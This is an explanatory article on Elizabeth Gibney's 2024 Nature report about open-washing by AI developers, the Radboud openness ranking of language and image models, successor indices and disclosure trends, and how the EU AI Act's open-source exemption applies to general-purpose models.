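# Elizabeth Gibney's 2024 Nature report on "open source" AI models and the openness ranking behind it

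## The report, the study it covered and the meaning of open-washing

"Not all 'open source' AI models are actually open: here's a ranking" is a news report by Elizabeth Gibney, published in the journal *Nature* on 19 June 2024. It concerns large language models, the programs that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the companies that call their models open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, lists the report on its website, with a summary stating that many of these models are described as open although access to their code and training data is restricted.

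Gibney profiled a study by two language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, took 46 systems that their makers describe as open, 40 that write text and six that make images, and graded them on 14 dimensions. For many of the systems, the makers shared little beyond the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that together determine its output. In an announcement on its website, *'Open-washing' generative AI*, Radboud University accuses Meta, Microsoft and Mistral of using the word "open" while shielding their models from scrutiny. On the day Gibney's report appeared, Lwin (2024), in *Nature reports Not all ‘open source’ AI models are actually open*, wrote that Amanda Brock, who heads OpenUK, a London non-profit for open technology, thought it useful and practical to grade openness on a sliding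 scale. This account of Gibney's report is based on the study and on published descriptions of the report.

### From software to language models

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and usually convert it into a compiled form that machines can run but people can hardly read. Someone with only the compiled form can use the program but will struggle to find out how it works or to change it. Under the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006), a program therefore counts as open source only if its maker supplies the source code in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying it, which rules out deliberately obscured code. The licence must also let anyone modify the program and pass it on without paying a royalty, and it may not exclude any group of people or field of use.

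For software, this gives something close to a yes-or-no test. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse observe that a person could tell whether software was open source by checking for the source code and an approved licence.

A language model has no single ingredient that corresponds to source code. Its developer writes training code and runs it on an enormous amount of text to produce the weights. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can read them like a program. The developer then trains this base model further to follow requests, often using human ratings of its answers, in a step called instruction tuning. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) report two common views of what counts as the source. Some people say it is at least the code for training and tuning. Others say the training data matters just as much, since the code yields nothing without it. Even a person who had both the code and the data could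 seldom repeat the process, because only a few large companies can pay for the computing power.

A model's weights are only partly like a compiled program. Developers modify weights directly by training them further, and many of the systems in the ranking started from another developer's weights. Weights are therefore more useful than a compiled program usually is to someone who wants to change the model, but they show very little about how the developer made it.

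A developer can release or withhold each of these parts separately:

| Part | What it is | What outsiders can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training code | The programs that prepare the data and train the model | Check the method, and repeat it if they can afford to |
| Base training data | The text from which the base model learns | Look for copyrighted, private or harmful material |
| Weights | The learned numbers, one set for the base model and another for the tuned one | Run the model on their own machines and train it further |
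| Instruction-tuning data | Sample requests and answers, and people's ratings of answers | Study what makes a chatbot behave as it does, or tune another model |
| Documentation | Scientific papers, and standard summaries of the model and its datasets | Learn what the developer did |
| Licence | The legal terms of use | Know what they may do with the rest |

The instruction-tuning data is easy to overlook, but it may be the part of a model that companies guard most closely. Producing it takes a great deal of human labour. An earlier survey, *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023), described the lack of such data as a major bottleneck for small research teams. When Meta (2024) announced its Llama 3 models, it attributed some of the biggest gains in quality to careful curation of this data. A company that releases the weights but keeps the tuning data is therefore withholding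 much of what went into making the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, whatever else the developer withholds. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, which also requires the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model processes), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. It does not require the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most models called open source are more accurately open-weight, because their developers release neither the training code nor the datasets. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) notes that there is no single agreed definition of openness in AI.

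### How open-washing works

Open-washing means claiming credit for openness while withholding what would allow scrutiny. Michelle Thorne, a scholar of internet and climate policy, coined the word in 2009 on the model of "greenwashing". Liesenfeld and Dingemanse describe it as a strategy in which AI companies collect "brownie points" for openness but withhold the critical facts about training and tuning, and so escape most of the scientific scrutiny and legal exposure that full openness would bring. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) includes in its definition the policymakers, regulators and consumers whom the label may influence.

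The writer Evgeny Morozov has complained that the term "open-washing" leaves "open" undefined, and the complaint has some merit here. Accusing a company of open-washing requires a standard of openness, which is a large part of why Liesenfeld and Dingemanse built a ranking. Anyone can check whether a company has published its training data, but whether it withheld the data to avoid scrutiny has to be inferred. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse themselves offer a more innocent explanation when they acknowledge that disclosure carries commercial and legal risks and that many developers naturally err on the side of caution. Such caution would explain why a company withholds its data, but not why it then calls the model open source.

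The chief sign of open-washing, in their account, is "release by blogpost", in which a company introduces its model and praises its openness in a blog post or press release instead of publishing a paper, as a research group would. They cite the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which presented a Falcon model as the top-ranked open-source model; the French company Mistral, which said it had the best open source models; and Alibaba and 01.AI in China, which called Qwen and Yi open source.

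They think Meta made the strongest claims. On 18 July 2023 Meta (2023) introduced Llama 2 as "the next generation of our open source large language model", but offered only the weights and some starting code. On 18 April 2024 Meta used nearly the same phrase for Llama 3 and called the new models the best open source models of their class. In the announcement, Meta said the training data came to over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from "publicly available sources", which it did not name, and promised a detailed research paper once it had finished training the whole family.

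In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative objected to the Llama 2 announcement for a different reason: the licence limits commercial use for some users and forbids certain purposes altogether. Meta could have answered that complaint by rewriting the licence, without publishing any more code or data. This is why Liesenfeld and Dingemanse distrust any test based on licences alone. A company could gain the benefits of open source just by putting the weights, the most inscrutable part of the system, under an approved licence.

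Blog posts of this kind usually include tables of benchmark results, which are scores on standard sets of test questions. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say these tables make a release look scientific without the scientific work. They call the result "little more than pseudoscience" because the company picks the tests and the competitors, and no independent reviewer examines the results.

Anyone with the hardware can download Llama 3's weights and rerun a public benchmark to check Meta's score, which makes Meta's results easier to verify than those of a company that releases nothing. The Llama 3 post also gave technical details of the architecture and tuning methods. But outsiders cannot tell from a rerun whether the training data contained the test material. In the Radboud University announcement, Dingemanse gives the example of a company whose model passes the bar exam. If the model was trained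 on the exam material, its result is like that of an open-book exam, and only someone who can inspect the data can find out. Outsiders also cannot repeat some of Meta's tests. Meta compared Llama 3 with three rivals on 1,800 prompts of its own, which it kept even from its own modelling teams so that nobody could tune the model to them. This was a sensible precaution, but readers of the post could not check the comparison.

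Liesenfeld and Dingemanse write that mainstream outlets repeated Meta's "open source" claim almost without exception. They cite headlines from *Wired* and *Fortune*, but two headlines are not enough to establish this. In the *Fortune* article (2024), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said he had pushed inside the company for a commercial licence for Llama 2 because language models would become basic infrastructure that everybody uses. Meta had also made a safety argument in 2023, saying that when many outsiders can stress-test a model, they find its faults sooner. These are serious reasons for releasing weights, but they do less to justify the words "open source", since an outsider can stress-test a model without learning anything about its training data.

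### The coffee comparison and the alleged harms

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse use fair-trade coffee to show where a weak standard might lead. The fair-trade movement began at the grass roots to get farmers and labourers better terms in world markets. Within a decade, multinationals such as Starbucks and Nestlé had adopted it and made it a marketing tool. Drawing on work by the sociologist Daniel Jaffee, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that companies take over such movements mainly by weakening their standards. They expect the same to happen to open AI if a licence alone decides what counts as open.

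The comparison is a warning about how standards erode, but it cannot show that the open-source standard has eroded. In the Llama 2 case, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard, publicly refused to relax it and asked Meta for a correction. The greater danger is that the label's meaning will shift in everyday use, over which the Initiative has little influence.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that open-washing hurts innovation, research and public understanding. They say large companies that get credit for openness without doing the work make it harder for small, truly open projects to find funding. They also say that scientists can no longer count on being able to take apart a model that its maker advertises as open source, and that the public receives impressive products with no way to learn how they work.

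The evidence for these harms is uneven. The survey measured what developers disclose and did not track money, so the first harm remains a plausible conjecture. The second has more support. In *Towards meaningful open AI*, Liesenfeld (2024) cites the image dataset LAION, which Abeba Birhane and others could audit because it was open. They found problematic material in it, and revisions and retractions followed. Nobody outside Meta can do the same for Llama's training data. Still, open weights protect researchers from losing access to a model, because a company cannot take back weights they have already downloaded. Liesenfeld and colleagues recall that OpenAI once withdrew access to its Codex model at three days' notice, which undercut the reproducibility of at least 100 research papers.

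The most telling case on public understanding is BERT, a language model that Google released as open source in 2018. Liesenfeld (2025), in *BERT*, traces open-washing back to this release. Google described the training data only vaguely, as English Wikipedia and a collection of novels, and few of the scientists who took up the model asked for more. The missing data did not stop a line of research from growing up around the model, and the paper that introduced it has over 125,000 citations. Liesenfeld complains that the lack of detail steered researchers towards what the model could do and away from how Google had built it.

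### From the 2023 tracker to the *Nature* report

The ranking that Gibney covered began a year earlier as a short conference paper with a live website. Liesenfeld and colleagues looked for open alternatives to ChatGPT and found at least 15 that had appeared within six months. They graded each as open, partly open or closed on 13 features, grouped under availability, documentation and access. Many projects had inherited undocumented data from the base models they built on. At most half shared their instruction-tuning data, and none had a peer-reviewed paper. The phrase "release by blog post" already appears in the conference paper.

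The survey also found legal problems that were hidden by the label "open". A popular Falcon model used a dataset called Baize, whose makers allowed only research use, but the Falcon team encouraged commercial use.

The mood in 2023 was still fairly hopeful. All 15 projects were significantly more open than ChatGPT. In AIhub's *“Open” alternatives to ChatGPT are on the rise* (2023), Liesenfeld welcomed the number of open alternatives. The team presented the work at a conference in Eindhoven that opened on 19 July 2023, the day after Meta announced Llama 2.

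Over the following year, the change was mainly in who was releasing models. According to Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, the early projects clearly aimed at meaningful openness. Then large companies released models that were open-weight at best, and some smaller developers stopped building their own and adapted Meta's or Mistral's, so their models had the same gaps in disclosure. The 2024 paper widened the survey to 46 systems, brought in image generators and added a legal argument, because the European Union's AI Act was about to give models with an open-source licence lighter duties. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse published it at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency held in Rio de Janeiro from 3 to 6 June 2024, and Gibney's report followed within two weeks. In February 2025 they introduced a successor to the tracker, the European Open Source AI Index, which they continue to update.

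## How the openness ranking works and what it found

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse searched the web for text generators advertised by their makers as open source, including those from both small teams and well-known companies. They judged each system only on what its maker had published. A maker that says nothing about its training data therefore gets no credit for disclosing it, even if outsiders have worked out what the data was.

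As in the 2023 survey, each system gets a grade of open, partial or closed on every dimension. Of the 14 dimensions, five concern availability, six documentation and three access. Anyone can propose a grade through a public data repository, with a link to evidence such as the maker's documentation or source code, and an expert reviews the proposal before it enters the table. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse contrast this with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a widely publicised assessment of AI developers, which they criticise for not letting people challenge its individual data points. Public evidence makes mistakes easier to find, but the study doesn't report how often two experts would agree on a grade.

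### BloomZ and Llama 2 compared

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse show how the grading works by comparing Llama 2 with BloomZ, a chat model that the BigScience Workshop, a research collaboration, introduced as open source in May 2023.

| Dimension | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Availability** | | |
| Code | Code for training, tuning and running the model | Only scripts for running it |
| Base training data | Described in great detail | "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" |
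| Base weights | Open | Behind a consent form |
| Instruction-tuning data | A documented public collection of prompts, xP3 | Over a million human comparisons of answers, kept private |
| Tuned weights | Open | On request |
| **Documentation** | | |
| Notes on the code | Thorough and up to date | None |
| Architecture | Several scientific papers and a code repository | Less detail, scattered over company websites and a preprint |
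| Preprint (a paper posted before peer review) | Several, with detail on data and tuning | One, vague on data and tuning |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Several, including an estimate of the carbon footprint | None |
| Model card (a standard summary of the model) | Detailed, with many cross-references | Minimal, with nothing on training data |
| Datasheet (a standard summary of the data) | Yes | None |
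| **Access** | | |
| Software package | None in a public package index | None in a public package index |
| API (a channel through which other programs use the model) | Through a service called Petals | Behind a sign-up form |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 for the code, a responsible-AI licence for the weights | Meta's own licence |

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse conclude that only BloomZ has a substantial claim to be open source, and that Llama 2 is at best open-weight. They find Llama 3 no different from Llama 2 in openness.

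### From grades to a score

Each of the 14 dimensions earns 1 point if graded open, 0.5 if partial and 0 if closed. The score is the unweighted sum, so the maximum is 14.

Equal weighting is a choice, and it can decide which of two models ranks higher. The two models in this table are invented:

| Invented model | Points for training data (2 dimensions) | Points for everything else (12 dimensions) | Score with equal weights | Score with data counted double |
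| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Model A's maker documents its work well but keeps all its data private, while Model B's maker shares all its data but documents little else. Model A ranks higher when all dimensions have equal weight, but Model B overtakes it once each data dimension counts for more than 1.5 points.

The ranking gives as much weight to a peer-reviewed paper as to all of the base training data, which is hard to defend if the purpose is to let outsiders inspect a model. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse reply that they chose equal weights for simplicity and transparency. They say someone who needs to know exactly what is in the training data could give it more weight, and since the grades are public, anyone can recalculate the order.

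The study doesn't report how much different weights would change the ranking, but no set of weights could put Llama 2 ahead of BloomZ, which does at least as well on every criterion. Reweighting matters most for models in the middle of the table, which are strong in some areas and weak in others.

Another objection is to using a score at all. The Model Openness Framework, from the Linux Foundation, sorts models into three classes according to which parts the developer has released under open licences. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports the view that such classes are more meaningful than a calculated index, because a developer can see from them what else to release to move up. A sum of points doesn't provide this guidance, since a developer can raise it as easily by writing a model card as by publishing data.

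### What the 2024 ranking found

Of the 40 text generators, OLMo Instruct (from the research institute AllenAI), BloomZ and AmberChat (from the LLM360 project) ranked highest. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse describe all three as close to fully open. For roughly the bottom third, developers released the weights and little or nothing else. Models from Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral ranked low, as did many of the models that other developers had built on them. Some systems were barely more open than ChatGPT, which the authors included as a closed reference point.

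Developers were least open about training data. Most systems in the bottom half came with only generic descriptions of their datasets, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse consider "obviously designed to evade legal scrutiny". Developers also rarely shared their tuning data, and blog posts and company preprints had almost entirely replaced peer-reviewed papers. The technical reports that existed tended to focus on performance.

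Most image generators have no instruction-tuning step, so for the six in the ranking, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse replaced the two tuning dimensions with watermarking (hidden marks that identify an image as synthetic) and prompt moderation (filters on what users may request). They grade disclosure, not the safeguard, so a maker that states it uses no watermark gets full marks and one that says nothing gets none. Stable Diffusion was far more open than the rest, some of which build on it. OpenAI's DALL-E, the closed reference point, was closed on every criterion.

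Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expected other media to need their own dimensions, and *MusGO* (2025) has since built on their framework to assess music generators.

### The case against testing a single feature

Regulators and buyers often want something simpler than 14 grades. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse show how to add the grades into a score, then divide the score into bands like those on EU energy labels or reduce it to open or closed. Each step loses information. They think the worst method is to judge a system on one feature alone.

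In Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's data, the number of text generators that count as open depends heavily on which feature is tested. Almost half qualify if open weights are enough, but only a handful do if the test is open instruction-tuning data. A licence test would also be lenient, because the most common licences among the text generators are ordinary open-source ones such as Apache 2.0, regardless of what else the makers withhold. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse predict that companies will lobby for the easiest features to count most, and they call their own chart of the options both "a manual for lobbyists" and a defence against them.

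This is a good argument against judging openness by weights or licences alone. It is weaker against a pass mark that requires several parts to be open, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that a regulator could use their scores to set a cutoff. The Open Source Initiative prefers a yes-or-no threshold to a spectrum, according to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*.

### Problems with the criteria

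To get full marks for base weights, a developer must share the weights and also open the training procedure to inspection. Read literally, this means a developer that lets anyone download its weights but keeps the procedure private gets only a partial grade. It also loses points for the same secrecy under code and architecture. The wording may also help to explain why fewer than half of the systems seemed to have open weights, a surprisingly low share for models that their makers call open. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse don't defend including the training procedure in this criterion.

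The licence criterion is lenient by comparison. A model gets full marks for either a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative or a responsible-AI licence, which forbids certain harmful uses. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025), such restrictions are arguably at odds with accepted definitions of open source, whatever their purpose. BloomZ's weights have a responsible-AI licence, so the study's main example of openness would fail a strict licence test.

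Liesenfeld and Dingemanse consider both ordinary open-source licences and responsible-AI licences desirable, and suggest that the first may suit minimal-risk systems and the second all others. This position is coherent on safety, but it makes the grade a measure of good licensing as well as of openness. Llama 2's licence also restricts harmful uses, but receives no credit for this. However, BloomZ's licence requires users to state that generated text comes from a machine, while Llama 2's only forbids them to pass it off as human. Llama 2's licence also had commercial terms. Kluwer Copyright Blog notes that it shut out companies with more than 700 million monthly users and prohibited using Llama 2 to improve other language models.

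Liesenfeld and Dingemanse care most about training data, but they concede that they are "only scraping the surface" of it. Even the most open developers in the survey described their data instead of sharing it, sometimes because of licensing restrictions. They often explained little about how they had processed the data, and large datasets combine so many edited sources that outsiders struggle to retrace them. An open grade for data may therefore mean only that the developer described it well. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also accept that some data must be assessed privately, for example where it might contain images of child sexual abuse, but they do not think this justifies companies disclosing nothing, especially when they advertise a system as open.

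### The European index in 2026

The European Open Source AI Index, which succeeded the 2024 table, also covers models for code, audio and video. A small team runs it as a non-profit resource. Under its *Contribution Guidelines*, outsiders still propose grades with links to sources, and the maintainers check them.

The team has changed both of the disputed criteria. In the descriptions accompanying the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry, the weights criterion covers only whether the weights are freely available. To fully meet the licence criterion, a model must now use licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, and these must cover the data sources and training code as well. BloomZ can't fully meet this standard. In a guide to the index, Dingemanse (2024) acknowledges that neither BloomZ nor Llama 3.1 is fully under an approved licence, though he still calls BloomZ's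 open-source claim well-founded. The Mistral entry has 14 criteria, but the filters on the index's main page now include only 12, omitting software packages and APIs.

On the list that Dingemanse and Liesenfeld published on 27 August 2026, with more than 120 models, the first five are:

1. YuLan, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence
2. Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative
3. BloomZ
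4. OLMo
5. SmolLM, from Hugging Face

Amber, one of the leaders in 2024, is seventh. Cohere's Command A, xAI's Grok 2 and Proton's Lumo come last, and Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen are only a few places higher. But a company's position varies widely between models. Meta has two models in the top 20, a speech recogniser and a small language model called MobileLLM, and OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper is twentieth. Large companies evidently can disclose more, since they do so for some of their smaller or more specialised models.

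Systems can qualify for the index because of how their makers advertise them, and Lumo shows how this can go wrong. Proton, a privacy-focused internet company, called its Lumo assistant open source, and Dingemanse (2025) ranked it as the least open system the index had ever included. Proton replied that Lumo is a service that uses several open models, including OLMo, rather than a model itself. Dingemanse answered that the only open code he could find was for the apps, and that users can't tell which model handles their question. He kept the ranking but conceded that Lumo might not be enough of a unified system to belong in the index. The complaint about Proton's advertising still holds, but Lumo's last place is not very informative because it compares a service with models.

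Some of the evidence is also out of date. Mistral released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, but several links in its European Open Source AI Index entry led to material on Mistral 7B, a much smaller model from 2023, including the preprint that earned a partial grade. Readers who follow those links are checking the wrong model, although the overall verdict, that Mistral released the weights and withheld the data, may well be right.

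The index may have affected how companies describe their models. Dingemanse says the team got Mistral to switch from "open source" to the more precise "open weights". But a December 2025 post on Dingemanse and Liesenfeld's site accused Mistral of conflating the two terms again.

### A different way of scoring

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched its own openness index on 1 December 2025. Under the company's *Openness Index Methodology*, a model's weights, training data and training method each get up to 3 points for access or disclosure and up to 3 for licensing. The company converts the total out of 18 to a score out of 100. It counts earlier documentation only if the developer states that it still applies to the new release, which avoids the kind of mistake in the Mistral entry.

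Artificial Analysis gives no points for papers, model cards or datasheets in themselves, so releasing the weights counts for more than in the 2024 ranking. A developer that posts its weights under an unrestricted licence and discloses nothing else gets 6 of the 18 points, or 33 out of 100. In the 2024 ranking, the two weights dimensions and the licence come to at most 3 of 14 points, or 21%. Artificial Analysis also gives closed models a larger share of the points. One with a full commercial API gets 2 of 18 points (11%), compared with half a point of 14 (under 4%) for API access in the 2024 ranking.

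The two systems nevertheless agree on much. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked OLMo first with a score of 89, gave NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 a 67, and gave no model a full score. It singled out OpenAI's gpt-oss models as a prominent case of open weights with minimal other disclosure. But Artificial Analysis presumes no "optimal" score, since safety, competition and legal compliance can all be reasons to withhold something, whereas Liesenfeld and Dingemanse hold that open is better than closed in most cases.

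### Whether disclosure is declining

A ranking of current models can't show a trend. The largest study of such a trend is *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Longpre, Akiki and colleagues. They obtained the complete download history of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models. Trained annotators then labelled the 200 most downloaded models of each week by hand, a total of 2,875 models that made up about half of all downloads.

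| Share of downloads | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models whose training data is named and public | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Models with no information on training data | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

Part of the fall could come from how the annotators treated adapted models, rather than from developers becoming less open. For a model adapted from another, the annotators looked only at the data added in the adaptation. If someone compresses a fully documented model to run on smaller machines and mentions no new data, the copy counts as undisclosed. Compressed models grew from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. The same rule can also make a model look more open than it is, since a version of Llama with public tuning data would count as disclosed even though Meta's data is secret.

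The starting point may also be too high. The annotators' instructions give BERT as an example of a model with public, disclosed data, but Liesenfeld treats Google's vague description of that data as the beginning of open-washing. By his standard, the share before 2023 would have been lower and the fall smaller.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) avoids the problem of repackaged copies by comparing successive releases from the same developers. Islam and Zaman audited 41 base models from 17 families, using 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index that cover training data, computing power and methods. The 27 open-weight models averaged 5.2 out of 24, and the 14 that came with training code and data averaged 16.1. They point out that part of this gap is built in, because access to code and data helped determine both the groups and the scores. Only one of the 27 open-weight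 models met the criterion on naming public datasets.

Across 24 comparisons between one release and the next, scores fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. This is weak evidence of a general decline, because 17 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 11 to six about a third of the time. Some families do show a clear direction, such as DeepSeek, which scored 6 for its first three releases and then 5, 4 and 3. Llama went from 10 to 6 and back up to 8. A lower score doesn't prove that a developer withdrew anything, because Islam and Zaman gave no credit for earlier documentation unless the developer said it still applied. They also relied on an AI model for the first round of coding, though both checked every entry.

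Their audit also shows that a total score can hide changes in what a developer discloses. AllenAI's OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 earned three points that OLMo 2 didn't, including one for describing the mix of subjects in the data, and missed three that OLMo 2 had earned, including one for reporting how much computing power the final training run used.

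## How the EU AI Act's open-source exemption works

The EU AI Act gives the developers of some open models lighter duties. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse wrote their study while legislators were still finishing the text, and they quote a draft of 24 February 2024. Under that draft, a company that released its model with a free and open-source licence would not have to provide detailed technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model. It would still have to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template that the AI Office, a new body inside the European Commission, had not yet written.

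Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expected developers to seek open-source status to escape the documentation and the scrutiny that comes with it. They also expected heavy lobbying over the template, because the meaning of "sufficiently detailed" would become "a million dollar question". They cite the legal scholar Kate Downing, who called the draft's approach to openness "choose your own adventure", and the open-policy advocate Alek Tarkowski, who warned that the draft set no meaningful standard for transparency about datasets.

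### What the law lifts and what it keeps

The exemption applies to general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) contain the rule, and recitals 102 to 104, which are not binding, explain the legislators' intent. The table is based on the articles as they appear in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The Act classifies the most capable models as having "systemic risk".

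| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
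| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation covers things such as the model's architecture, training process, data and energy use. Developers don't publish it; according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on developers' duties, they give it to the AI Office on request. The exemption therefore reduces what regulators can see, but scientists and the public would not have seen these documents anyway. Under the adopted law, developers of both open and closed models must publish the public summary, although Liesenfeld and Dingemanse described it as something that open developers would face "instead" of the documentation.

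Companies that build on an open model lose more information because of the exemption. An ordinary developer must tell them what type of training data it used, where the data came from and how it curated the data. An exempt developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and usage, but these requirements don't cover training data. Developers in the openness ranking were least forthcoming about their training data.

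The recitals don't fully justify the gap. Under recital 102, an open licence with public weights, architecture and usage information counts as ensuring "high levels of transparency and openness". But the legislators accept in recital 104 that such a release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the training data, so they kept the requirements for a copyright policy and a public summary. The same reasoning would have supported keeping at least the parts of the documentation that deal with data.

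The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but changed none of these rules. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), skips from Article 50 to Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer give such a code general validity across the EU, although developers may still follow an approved one to show that they comply. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

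### The Commission's tests

The Act doesn't define "open source". Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) points out that this leaves the European Commission some flexibility in enforcement. In July 2025, the Commission set out its interpretation in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

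Many small developers don't need the exemption because their models don't count as general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations. The Commission raised the threshold after a consultation because the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not think the rules should cover.

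The rules also don't apply to most people who adapt someone else's model. They normally become responsible for the new version only if adapting it took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24, far more than tuning typically takes. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse grade adapted models like any others, so their ranking includes many systems whose makers owe the EU no documentation, whether or not the licence is open source.

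A developer that does have duties must pass four tests to qualify for the exemption.

To qualify for the exemption, a model must not pose systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk if training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold for a general-purpose model, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but the exemption is unavailable unless the Commission agrees.

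A licence counts as open source under the Act only if it lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model.

The developer must not charge for those rights, directly or indirectly. Hartnett (2024), in *State of Open*, quotes recital 103, under which components "provided against a price or otherwise monetised" should not benefit from the exemption. The Commission also excludes developers that require personal data in exchange for access, unless they use the data only for security and gain nothing from it commercially.

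The model's weights must be public, along with information on its architecture and usage, in enough detail for people to exercise their rights under the licence. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations. It should also explain how to build the model into other systems.

The guidelines contain examples for the licence and payment tests:

| Subject | Disqualifies the model | Acceptable |
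| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Payment, or hosting only on a site that charges or carries paid advertising | Reasonable identity checks that don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country |
| Use | Research-only or non-commercial terms; extra licensing above a number of monthly users; separate commercial licences for certain uses | Specific, proportionate restrictions against serious risks to safety, security or fundamental rights |
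| Redistribution | A ban on passing on the model or its parts | Crediting the author; passing the model on under the same or comparable terms |
| Services | Compulsory paid support or training | Optional support, or premium versions with extra tools |

The Commission writes that a licence should allow use without any restrictions beyond attribution and sharing on comparable terms, but four paragraphs later it allows safety restrictions. The two statements are compatible only if the second is a narrow exception to the first. The Commission is still more permissive here than the Open Source Initiative, and BloomZ's responsible-AI licence might qualify, provided its restrictions are proportionate and objective.

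### Three cases

Suppose that three developers release new general-purpose models free of charge, with public weights and adequate information on architecture and usage.

| | Model with a Llama-style licence | Model with secret data | Very large documented model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Below 10^25 | Below 10^25 | Above 10^25 |
| Licence | Extra permission required above 700 million monthly users | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
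| Training code and data | Private | Private | Public |
| Exempt under the guidelines | No | Yes | No |
| Likely place in the openness ranking | Low | Low | At or near the top |

The Llama-style model does not qualify for the exemption because its license includes a user threshold, a kind of term that the Commission names as disqualifying. Hardly any company has 700 million monthly users, so the clause does not affect most people who download the model, but the developer still loses the whole exemption. The model also does poorly in the ranking, though for different reasons. The developer could qualify for the exemption by deleting the clause and any similar restrictions, without disclosing anything more about its data.

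Without the clause, the developer of the model with secret data qualifies through its Apache 2.0 licence and can keep its training code and datasets private. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. In the 2024 ranking, the model would get only 5 of 14 points with full marks for both sets of weights, the licence, the architecture and the model card, plus a little more if the summary were informative. The law and the ranking disagree most clearly here, on the kind of model that most worried Liesenfeld and Dingemanse.

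The very large model gets no relief, however much its developer discloses. This makes some sense, because the developer has already written most of what the documentation would contain and could reuse it. The main burden is evaluating the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents, and publishing the training data doesn't fulfil any of those duties. The cybersecurity duty fits open models less well. According to the Commission's FAQ, one of its purposes is to prevent theft, but preventing theft is of little use once anyone can download the weights.

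### Which parts of the warning held

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse were right that a licence could decide how the law treats a model. If two models are below the systemic-risk threshold and their developers are equally secretive about data, but one has a user threshold in its licence, only the other can qualify for the exemption. They were also right that the law would leave officials to decide what "open source" means.

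They feared that companies would use this opening to weaken the definition. The Commission instead tightened it on licences, excluding the terms that Meta had used for Llama 2. Its treatment of training data is much closer to what they feared, but legislators had already made that choice in Article 53(2), which leaves training data out of what an exempt developer must publish.

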